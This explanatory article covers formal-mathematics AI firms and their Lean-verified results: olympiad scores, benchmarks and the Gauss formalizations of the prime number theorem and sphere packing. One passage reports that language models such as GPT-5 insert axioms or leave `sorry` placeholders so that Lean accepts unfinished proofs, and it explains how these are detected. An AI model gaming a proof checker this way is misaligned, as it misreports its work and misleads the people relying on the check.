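# Formal-mathematics AI companies and their claims about open problems: Harmonic, Math Inc and others

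## The companies, their claims, and what a machine-checked proof shows

Formal-mathematics AI companies build systems that write mathematical proofs a computer can check. Most of them use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Since 2025 three startups, Harmonic, Math Inc and Axiom Math, have presented their systems' results as evidence that AI can do mathematics, and soon other exacting work, without a person checking every line. The results include a gold-medal score on a school olympiad, formal versions of famous theorems and solutions to research problems. The machine check covers less than the companies' publicity tends to suggest, and the value of the results depends a good deal on what it covers.

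### The companies

Harmonic was founded in 2023 by Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood, and Tudor Achim, its chief executive. They want to build "mathematical superintelligence". Tenev used the term in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Mathematical Superintelligence* to mean AI combined with tools for formal verification. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) contrasted that aim with the artificial general intelligence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, returns its answers as annotated Lean code. In 2025 it performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students.

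Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (Axios, January 2026) reported that Nvidia was joining the round. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to software in C and chip designs in Verilog, with usage-based pricing, according to *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle recreated part of its reactor's control software in four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt.

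Math Inc's chief executive is Jesse Han, a mathematician who worked at OpenAI and founded another AI company, Morph Labs. According to AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*, he and Floris van Doorn proved in Lean that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the usual axioms. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, works with Han. The company's AI agent, Gauss, turns existing mathematics into Lean. According to *Math*, in the startup directory VCBacked, Math Inc had raised $15 million in seed money as of March 2026, far less than Harmonic.

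Christian Szegedy, whose forecasts are part of the history of Gauss, has a company affiliation that is harder to establish. He did influential work on image recognition at Google, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and left it in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) introduced him as chief scientist of Morph Labs in September 2025, days before Math Inc announced a major result from Gauss. AletheAI, a separate company, lists him as its co-founder and chief executive.

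Carina Hong left a doctorate at Stanford to start Axiom Math, and The Information reported that she was seeking $50 million before she had a product. Axiom raised $64 million at a $300 million valuation in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). It raised another $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation in March 2026. In TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong*, she described the goal as a system that improves itself by making conjectures and proving them. Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist, took leave from the University of Virginia to become Axiom's founding mathematician. The company told Axios that by May 2026 five journals had accepted papers containing proofs from its system, AxiomProver (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

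By contrast, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the Chinese firms behind DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover, do not depend on formal mathematics. DeepSeek develops general-purpose language models and ByteDance owns TikTok. Their provers are research projects inside these much larger businesses.

None of the startups plans to make its money from theorems. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) described Axiom's second round as a bet on "verified AI", and Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) noted that tools like Axiom's could one day check AI-generated code. Math Inc's market is similar. Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* makes the case for the investment on behalf of Hack VC, one of the company's investors. It acknowledges the risk that comes with having no general rule requiring formal verification of AI-generated software, and describes the investment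 as a bet that verification will become the norm. A mathematical result from one of these companies is therefore also a demonstration that nobody has to check its product's output by hand.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language, and a formal proof of it. Achim compares checking the proof to checking a list of chess moves. The theorem is the claim that one position on the board can lead to another, and the proof lists the moves. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, tests each move against the rules and confirms that the last one reaches the promised position. The result doesn't depend on how anyone found the moves. In a simple logical example, the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and two moves prove C. If one of the premises were missing, the kernel would reject that proof.

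Lean proofs normally rely on at most three axioms beyond the logic built into the language. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes related objects equal once a mathematician has grouped them into classes. The axiom of choice supplies an element from any non-empty set. People and AI systems usually write short commands, called tactics, which Lean expands into the full list of steps for the kernel to check.

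Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. A proof can cite a Mathlib theorem much as a program calls a function. When Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it only cited the theorem in Mathlib. Gaps in the library limit what can be formalized. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, so the company could not yet formalize proofs there.

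Two features of Lean can make an unfinished proof look finished. The first is the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of any missing proof, printing a warning. This lets people sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later, but until they do, any result that depends on `sorry` is unproved. The second is the ability to declare new axioms. Someone stuck on a lemma (an intermediate result) can declare it an axiom and derive the rest, and the kernel will accept every step because each one follows from the enlarged set of axioms.

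Language models have used this shortcut. Poiroux (2025) took questions about Gauss on the Lean community's forum in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, where Matthew Ballard recalled Szegedy remarking on GPT-5's tendency to insert axioms. One Lean command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, so inserted axioms are easy to detect. The same list shows any leftover `sorry`. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, pointed the forum to SafeVerify, a tool that also checks whether earlier code in a file has changed the theorem's statement.

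The kernel's strictness also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so each attempt must be scored. A person or another model has to score a proof written in English, and either can miss a gap in a fluent argument. The kernel accepts or rejects each proof, so a persuasive but wrong one gets no reward, and the check takes little computation and can be run any number of times. The model can therefore guess freely. Achim said that the part of Aristotle that reasons informally makes "enormous quantities of mistakes", which do no harm because only what passes the check is kept.

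Labenz seems to go too far when he concludes, in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution interview, that only the computing power available for reinforcement learning limits Aristotle's performance, at least in principle. The kernel can score a proof only after someone has supplied a formal statement, and its score doesn't show whether the statement was worth learning from. If every attempt at a problem fails, a yes-or-no score also gives the model nothing to learn from.

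### What the check leaves open

Tenev said that if a proof passes, no person needs to verify it, provided that the kernel has no bug and nobody made an error in setting up the statement. The kernel is small and many people have examined it, so in practice the problems come from errors in the statement.

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. The kernel can check the proofs, but it cannot check whether the statements mean what the mathematician intended. A formal statement with a different meaning is called a misformalization.

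Rute gave a toy example in the thread that Poiroux opened. Suppose a proof needs the fact that one half is less than one, and an AI system writes:

`theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num`

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `norm_num` is a tactic for arithmetic. Lean accepts the theorem. But nothing in the line specifies what kind of numbers these are, and Lean's default is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, where division drops the remainder. There 1/2 is 0, and the theorem amounts to 0 < 1. It is true, and it is the wrong theorem. The intended one would need a label marking the numbers as rational or real. Small variations on Rute's line show how differently the same slip can turn out:

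| Statement | As rational numbers (intended) | As natural numbers (Lean's default) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 < 1 | true | true, because 0 < 1 |
| 0 < 1/2 | true | false, because 1/2 is 0 |
| 1/2 = 0 | false | true |

A system would fail to prove the statement in the second row, even though it reads like a basic fact taught in school. For the third row, the system would produce a valid proof of a statement that is false as a reader would naturally understand it.

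Rute was asking about the intermediate lemmas of a long project. A wrong lemma there does limited damage because it usually turns out to be useless at the next step. Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times with Gauss, which sometimes skipped the bad lemmas and sometimes used them. He added that people often had to step in because many misformalized lemmas cannot be proved. Once the kernel has accepted the final theorem without placeholders or extra axioms, that theorem holds as stated, even if some intermediate lemmas were wrong. A reader then has to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which may be a tiny part of the file. New definitions add to this reading, and in the same thread the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said he was "very unclear" about how well such systems would handle them.

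The formal statement of an open problem can contain a mistake that no later step will expose. If the mistake makes the formal version easier than the real problem, a system that searches for any proof is likely to find the easy one. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* says that its proofs "critically did not require human checking". This is right about the proofs, but it doesn't cover whether the Lean statements match the exam paper. The same goes for AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean itself before a separate checker goes through the proof.

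A correct proof of the intended statement may not be new. The kernel does not search the literature, and Mathlib holds only part of known mathematics, so a theorem's absence from the library is weak evidence that it is new. The check also does not show whether a theorem is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean helps only with correctness, since it will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Harmonic has turned to mathematicians to judge what is interesting. Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026) reported that the company and the American Institute of Mathematics would build a benchmark from problems that working mathematicians select, starting with more than 50 in number theory.

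The finished file also doesn't reliably show how much people helped. When forum members asked what "human supervision" of Gauss had meant in its prime number theorem project, Poiroux answered that people wrote the blueprint, a detailed plan that splits a large proof into small lemmas, and refined it wherever the agent got stuck. They also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Ono told Axios that AxiomProver had in some cases produced a complete proof of an open research problem on its own in roughly 24 hours, after which mathematicians wrote the accompanying paper. The kernel would check both kinds of work in the same way, so outsiders depend on the company's account of who did what, or on tests they run themselves.

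### Three kinds of evidence

Contest and benchmark scores can show how reliably a system proves statements of known difficulty and how it compares with rivals on the same problems. The organizers choose the problems and already have solutions, so nobody has to judge whether a result is new, and the statements are short enough to check by eye. Success on problems designed to be solvable in a few hours is weak evidence of how a system would do at research, where nobody knows whether a short solution exists. The scores may also be becoming less useful for telling companies apart. Dahme writes that Olympiad-style proving is "increasingly reproducible", though Hack VC has invested in a company that competes on something else.

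Formalizing a theorem that has already been proved can show whether a system can carry a long argument through to the end, supplying the steps that human authors skip and keeping hundreds of lemmas consistent. Success increases confidence in the existing proof and produces material that later proofs can reuse, but it does not produce a new theorem. How impressive this is depends heavily on the starting point. A system that works from a research paper has done far more than one that works from a blueprint whose lemmas are each a line or two long.

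Only solving an open problem can show that an AI system has found new mathematics, but a machine-checked proof is not enough to establish this. The formal statement may not capture the original question, an old paper may already contain the answer, or a person may have supplied the main idea. Some problems have also stayed open mainly because few people tried them, so a specialist has to judge a problem's difficulty before anyone can say how much its solution shows about the system.

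## Contest and benchmark results: Aristotle, Seed-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover

In 2025 Harmonic, ByteDance and DeepSeek each published an account of how its prover works. All three provers break hard problems into lemmas and combine Lean with a language model that can reason in ordinary language. They differ mainly in how much of a proof the model writes before Lean checks it and in what they use the lemmas for.

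### How Aristotle builds a proof

*Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Der and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts: a program that searches for Lean proofs, a reasoning system that supplies it with lemmas, and a separate geometry solver.

The search starts from Lean code with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs. At each point Lean returns a state, which lists what remains to prove and the facts available for proving it. A language model proposes actions, each made up of one or more tactics, and Lean runs them and returns the new states. The same model also estimates how promising each state is, which guides the search.

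Some actions split a goal into several. Suppose the goal is to prove something about every whole number, and the model proposes treating even and odd numbers separately. Lean returns two states, and the proposal works only if the search can prove both. If the model has also proposed induction, only one of the two approaches has to work. So a state is proved if any one of its actions succeeds (an OR), and an action succeeds only if all the states it leads to are proved (an AND). Aristotle picks the action that looks most promising and works first on whichever of its goals looks hardest, because if that goal can't be proved, any time spent on the others is wasted.

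Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state, so Aristotle merges states that have the same goals, assumptions and variable names. This turns the search tree into a graph and avoids repeated work. Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of a goal, and if it succeeds, it can abandon that goal. Disproving statements is useful outside contests too. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written, and gave counterexamples, when Harmonic ran it on a few chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao.

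For harder problems, the reasoning system first drafts a proof in ordinary language. It rewrites the draft as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, translates the lemma statements into Lean, and corrects them when Lean reports errors. The search then tries to prove the lemmas, followed by the theorem. The drafts typically have gaps and some translated lemmas are wrong, but enough lemmas are right to help. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas it proved and has the model write a new list. The prompt instructs the model to consider that the strategy may be unworkable, and also that the steps may be too big for the search.

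On large runs, Harmonic also retrains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. After a round of failed attempts, the model learns from the records of its searches and tries again. Before the IMO, this retraining led to proofs of difficult problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget. Retraining also helps with definitions that have few theorems in Mathlib, because the model can learn from its early attempts how to chain basic facts together.

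The geometry solver, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It begins with a diagram that has numerical coordinates and measures which of its rules could apply, for example which triangles look similar. It then tries to derive those facts from the assumptions of the problem. To do so it keeps tables of equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. Harmonic based the approach on AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry system, and added a table for squared lengths. The table is useful because two lines AB and CD are perpendicular exactly when

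AC² + BD² = AD² + BC²

This equation is linear in the squared lengths, so Yuclid can reason about right angles by elimination. It runs up to 500 times faster than the first AlphaGeometry. On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems, with the diagrams prepared in advance, it solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the rest in about 0.4 seconds.

### Aristotle at the 2025 IMO

Aristotle solved five of the six problems, which would have won a student a gold medal. People at Harmonic translated each problem into Lean by hand. According to Achim and colleagues, people formalized nothing else, and Aristotle produced the many lemmas in the proofs. Some problems ask for an unknown value, such as the constant in Problem 3. For these, a language model with programming tools first proposed candidate answers (4 for Problem 3), and Aristotle then had to prove the answer correct. Harmonic used a model with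 more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma system in parallel, repeated the revision loop several times and retrained the model along the way.

Problem 4 shows what the translation into Lean can add. The sequence starts with a positive integer that has at least three proper divisors, meaning divisors smaller than the number itself. Each new number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before it, and the task is to find which starting numbers let the sequence continue forever. Starting from 6 gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the sequence stays at 6. Starting from 12 gives 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which is prime, so the sequence stops.

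One of Aristotle's drafts claimed that once a term is smaller than the one before it, the sequence is "strictly decreasing" from then on, and that this is possible for an infinite sequence of positive integers only if it eventually becomes constant. This mixes up several meanings of "decreasing". A strictly decreasing sequence falls at every step, like 9, 7, 4, so a sequence of positive integers can't do this forever. A sequence of positive integers that never rises can be infinite, but it must eventually become constant, like 9, 7, 7, 7. A sequence that falls once may rise again, like 9, 7, 8. The draft had shown only that the sequence falls once, but it drew a conclusion that holds for sequences that never rise.

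These are different statements in Lean, so a proof that confused them would fail. Aristotle kept the draft's main idea, filled in the missing steps and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A human grader might also have caught the slip, but it's easy to miss in an argument that otherwise follows the usual route.

Lean also seems to have influenced which proofs Aristotle found. Problem 1 concerns lines through points in a triangular grid, and a typical solution uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but cumbersome to state in Lean. Aristotle instead found a more algebraic argument about permutations that leave no element in its place, unlike most of the human proofs Harmonic had seen.

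### Seed-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover

Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, sends it to Lean and revises it in response to the errors. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Seed-Prover to write lemmas as separate theorems before attempting the main theorem. Lean can then check each lemma on its own, and the system can store the proved ones for later attempts.

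Seed-Prover has three levels of effort. The light setting takes an hour or two and makes 8 to 16 attempts, revising each one up to 8 to 16 times. This was enough to solve a 2022 IMO problem that otherwise took the model 8,192 independent attempts. The medium setting adds separate rounds of work on difficult lemmas, and its proofs can exceed 1,000 lines. The heavy setting begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each one, and over several days it accumulates thousands of facts. It then uses a few hundred of the most valuable in the final attempt. Lemmas that the system had rarely managed to prove were often needed in the final proof.

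Accounts of ByteDance's 2025 IMO result differ on whether it was silver or gold because Seed-Prover finished one proof after the deadline. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced a silver-medal performance with four problems solved, while the abstract of the Seed-Prover paper gives the number as five. By the July 18 deadline, after three days of work, Seed-Prover had solved Problems 2 to 5 and made partial progress on Problem 1. The IMO certified a score of 30 out of 42, which is silver. The proof of Problem 1 took another four days of search and came to 4,000 lines. With that proof, the score would have been 35, enough for gold. Achim and colleagues credit Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which is too generous if the deadline counts.

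DeepSeek used lemmas mainly to improve training. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, outlines a proof in Lean, stating each step and leaving its proof as `sorry`. A much smaller prover then tries to prove each step. If it proves them all, DeepSeek combines them into a complete proof and pairs it with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained the final 671-billion-parameter model on hundreds of these examples before reinforcement learning.

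The steps also serve as training problems, because a model that can't prove a theorem may still prove some of its steps and learn from them. During training, DeepSeek found that the model's proofs often departed from the outlines in its own reasoning. Penalizing proofs that left out the planned lemmas improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

### Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench

Researchers compared provers in 2025 mainly on two collections of problems already written in Lean. The easier one, miniF2F, has 488 problems in two equal halves, one for development and one for testing. They come from school contests, including the IMO, and from a dataset of simpler exercises called MATH. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of the test half, a record when DeepSeek published it in April 2025. The breakdown that Ren and colleagues give is more informative than the total:

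| Source of the test problems | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|
| IMO | 10 of 20 |
| AIME (US school contest) | 14 of 15 |
| AMC (US school contest) | 35 of 45 |
| MATH dataset | 128 of 130 |
| Other | 30 of 34 |

More than half of the test problems come from MATH, and the model solved almost all of those but only half of the IMO problems. Its overall score was 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Three months later, Seed-Prover solved all but one of the 244 test problems, using its heavier settings on the hardest.

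PutnamBench has about 660 Lean problems drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of them. According to *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance Seed's public code page for the project, Seed-Prover solved 331 in July 2025, and its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved 88% by December. Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

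These scores reflect very fast progress in 2025, but neither benchmark has much room left to measure further improvement. Some of the remaining PutnamBench problems may be unsolved because their Lean statements are wrong. Benchmarks do contain such errors. DeepSeek, for example, tested on a revised version of miniF2F and still made further changes to it.

Difficulty in Lean doesn't always match difficulty for people. A few AMC questions that are fairly simple on paper were among the hardest miniF2F problems for Seed-Prover, because counting the roots of a polynomial is awkward in Lean. Combinatorics was a more general weakness. Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 algebra problems from past IMOs but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. On CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, it solved 30 of 100 problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 12.

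### Objections to the formal results

Meiburg (2025), who had helped produce Aristotle's result, posted about it on the Lean community's forum in *Harmonic*. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator who has formalized many olympiad problems, asked whether Harmonic had given Aristotle the problems "in easy mode", with the answers included. Achim replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover received nothing else from it. Myers's concern is reasonable, and another coordinator wrote in *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* that including the answer to Problem 4 in a prompt would amount to cheating. If the separate system did find the answers, most of the objection no longer applies, but Achim would not say how that system worked.

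Myers also objected that each company had written its own Lean statements. One correct translation of a problem can be much harder to prove than another. He had posted Lean versions on July 16 in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) and warned that companies that didn't agree on a common version would be evading comparison. Achim answered that there had been no official AI competition, and so no official statements. Myers replied that he believed the IMO had been ready to supply them. Another forum member, Bhavik Mehta, noticed that the theorem statements in Harmonic's problem files did not match those in its solution files.

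The most awkward objection for Harmonic was to Aristotle's use of `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a calculation by running it as a compiled program instead of giving the kernel steps to check. A proof that uses it therefore depends on an extra axiom, which amounts to assuming that Lean's compiler is correct. Aristotle's proofs of Problems 3 and 4 both used the command, mostly for trivial facts. In Problem 3 it confirmed that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked the uses by hand and judged them correct. Myers argued that a proof that needs this kind of review is an informal solution and should not be called formally verified. He put geometry solvers that rely on diagrams in the same category. ByteDance released its geometry solution as a PDF and the other four as Lean files.

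Achim defended `native_decide` as a powerful tool and said Harmonic could switch it off with little loss of performance, which may well be true. Nobody in the thread found an error in the proofs. But Harmonic had presented the proofs as needing no human checking, and by the standards of leading Lean experts, that claim was too strong for two of the five problems.

It is also unclear how much time and computing power the results took. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked how long the whole process had taken, and Achim did not answer in the thread. Harmonic announced its result on July 28, ten days after ByteDance's deadline. Myers thanked the company for waiting, so the delay may only have been courtesy, but outsiders cannot tell how many problems Aristotle would have solved by July 18. Students get nine hours over two days, and even Seed-Prover 1.5 needed up to 16.5 hours for the same five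 problems, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

### Gold medals without Lean

OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems in 2025 with proofs in ordinary language. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that an experimental general-purpose model had worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists graded each solution. IMO coordinators graded the proofs from Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model, which scored 35 points (Google DeepMind, 2025).

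The conditions behind these results compare well with those behind the formal ones. OpenAI's model read the same exam paper as the students and kept to the same hours, and nobody translated the problems first. The advantage of the formal systems was that Lean could check their proofs without expert graders. Achim and colleagues argue that this matters more as proofs get longer, because checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as writing one. But expert graders were available for the six olympiad problems, so the advantage there was small.

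Google DeepMind had used Lean a year earlier in AlphaProof, which together with AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points at the 2024 IMO, one point short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024). In November 2025, DeepSeek also turned to proofs in ordinary language with DeepSeekMath-V2, which relies on a trained model to grade them.

The best-known results of the 2026 IMO came from companies that do not specialize in formal mathematics. A language model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company, was the first AI to get a perfect score, according to Richard Chen (*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026) reported that a Huawei model also got a perfect score. A gold medal from 2025 therefore no longer distinguishes Harmonic from its competitors.

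### Contest scores and research

Even at the time, the 2025 medals were weaker evidence of progress than they looked. Epoch AI pointed out in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. This mix made it hard to distinguish between the systems. Aristotle, Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model worked in quite different ways, but all solved the same five problems.

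Research also requires skills that the IMO barely tests. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto whom Willison also quoted, noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles for AI. The contest is an imperfect guide to research ability even in people. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, observed that many top mathematicians never did well in such contests, and many top scorers became competent but not outstanding mathematicians.

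These are good reasons not to infer research ability from a medal, but they were a poor guide to how soon AI would do research. Marcus called it "pure fantasy" to predict that world-class AI mathematicians would arrive within a year. In October 2026, about fifteen months after the contest, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a broad range of new results by an internal model on open problems, along with Lean versions of proofs.

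Contests have one advantage over most claims about research because everyone can see the failures. Harmonic had to report that Aristotle missed Problem 6, but a company that picks its own open problems can announce only its successes. Myers asked Harmonic to commit to listing every problem it had tried and failed to solve if it ever announced that it had solved an open one. Another forum member, Andy Jiang, thought this was as strange as asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had failed to answer. Myers replied that a company aiming for mathematical superintelligence should expect people to ask about its success rate. Achim replied to the thread but did not take up the request.

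## Formalizing theorems already proved: Gauss and Szegedy's forecasts

Christian Szegedy has argued since 2019 that AI will overtake human mathematicians by learning to translate the mathematical literature into formal proofs. In 2025, Math Inc's agent Gauss began to show that such translation was possible on a large scale. Within a year, general-purpose models were doing far more of it.

### Szegedy's argument and his dates

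Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a system that learns to translate ordinary mathematics into a form a machine can verify, with as little human help as possible. Doing this well takes strong reasoning as well as a command of language, so Szegedy saw autoformalization as a promising way for AI to learn general reasoning across mathematics and computer science.

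Published proofs skip steps, so a system translating them into Lean must prove the missing ones. Each proof that Lean verifies becomes training data, and the improved system can attempt harder papers. In a 2025 interview with TWIML AI, Szegedy presented such verified data as the way to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields.

The weak point is misformalization, because a system can also learn from correct proofs of the wrong statements. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, reported that language models translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly, which the researchers considered surprisingly high.

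Szegedy's forecasts became bolder. In 2019 he expected autoformalization to make possible a "human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade". The mathematician Michael Harris, in *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, asked whether there is exactly one human level. In 2022 Szegedy moved the date to 2026, by which time he expected computers to match or surpass human mathematicians at solving problems. Roberts (2023) reported this forecast in the New York Times article *AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*.

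Szegedy kept to that date when Ornes (2026) interviewed him for *The Great Disruption*, a Science News article that gives his affiliation as Math Inc. He predicted that AI would solve problems that humans can't by the end of the year. He also said the problem-solving part of mathematics "will basically vanish", leaving people to steer research toward the areas they care about. Ornes added that AI had not yet reached that level.

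### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is approximately x/log x. The strong version gives a more accurate formula and limits its error:

π(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt/log t + O(x·exp(−c√(log x)))

Here c is a positive constant, and the O term means the error is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion. The simple formula x/log x is off by about 2.6 million, and the integral by about 1,700.

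Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich led a project to prove the theorem in Lean. Its plan, *Prime Number Theorem And*, laid out three routes, the most general of which led to the strong error term. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the project had proved the basic theorem and was still aiming for an explicit bound on the error. Ornes reported that in July, 18 months into the work, Tao and Kontorovich announced that progress had slowed.

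On September 11, Math Inc announced that Gauss had finished the strong version in three weeks. The company's project page describes about 25,000 lines of Lean, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions, and says Gauss had "targeted human scaffolding".

Members of the Lean forum soon found that Gauss had a lot of scaffolding. The human-written blueprint mapped the dependencies between lemmas. Adam Topaz observed that most of the lemmas were steps an ordinary proof would leave implicit, and Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense compared with those of other projects. When Gauss failed on a lemma, it analyzed the cause, such as a misformalization, a step that was too big or a mistake in the human-written mathematics. A mathematician then added intermediate steps. One statement about an antiderivative needed a network of smaller lemmas. Gauss could manage larger steps toward the end of the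 project.

Gauss wrote the four main files leading up to the final theorem. Math Inc adapted the last file and two others from Tao and Kontorovich's project. It changed a few statements, including the exponent in the error term, and used Gauss to repair the proofs. So that project seems to have already had much of the final argument for a weaker error term. Poiroux said Math Inc had not trained Gauss on it.

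The code was also hard to reuse. Jason Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them basic, and another member found none of the structures that people normally use to organize a large Lean project. An automated search found a duplicate lemma and others that followed trivially from Mathlib. Wrenna Robson called the design "nearly useless in and of itself", though she thought better training could fix it.

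Math Inc's comparison of three weeks with 18 months is therefore misleading. Rute pointed out that many of the volunteers were still learning Lean, and that experts had probably formalized other versions of the theorem faster. The volunteers were also building tools for others to use, while Gauss only had to finish the proof. Loeffler and Stoll mention that Song and Yao had already formalized a version with the same kind of error term in Isabelle, another proof checker, so the strong theorem had been formalized before, though not in Lean. A fairer comparison would be with an expert working from the same blueprint and trying only to finish the proof.

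Even so, Gauss wrote most of a long proof quickly, and the experts were impressed. Kontorovich called it "a great achievement" with "many caveats". Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said he would be "elated" if Math Inc beat him to it. Rute doubted that the method could do that yet, partly because Math Inc's own mathematician would first have to learn the proof. Rute also linked to a post by Tao that might have criticized the comparison, but he wasn't sure what Tao was referring to, so the post is weak evidence of Tao's opinion.

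Patrick Shafto runs expMath, the program at the US defense research agency DARPA that helped fund Gauss. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2026), he called the year's progress "amazing" but noted that people had still corrected translations and spelled out proofs by hand.

### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

In February 2026 Gauss completed a formal proof of a much more recent theorem, Maryna Viazovska's 2016 result that the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions places their centers on the E8 lattice. The spheres then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof uses a result by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies that turns certain functions into upper limits on density. If a function f is never positive at distances of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative, then no packing can be denser than f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a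 ball of radius ½. Viazovska found a "magic" function for which this limit is exactly the density of the E8 packing.

Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska had started formalizing the proof in March 2024. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, by Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, people had written the blueprint, defined sphere packings and their density, stated the main theorem and developed much of the theory behind the magic function before Gauss took over. They had not proved how the function's two parts behave under the Fourier transform. This step involves deforming a path of integration that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined, and Mathlib had few tools for it.

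Gauss proved this and everything else that was missing in five days. The team had expected the remaining work to take another six months, according to Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later cleanup reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found the cleanup harder than generating the proof. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2.

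The result upset some of the project's members. Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that Math Inc had shared some partial results in the fall of 2025 and "then the communication stopped". His team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work. Poiroux replied that Math Inc was very small and had concentrated on improving Gauss, and that the complete proof had surprised the company too. He conceded that the silence could have looked deliberate and promised more care in future.

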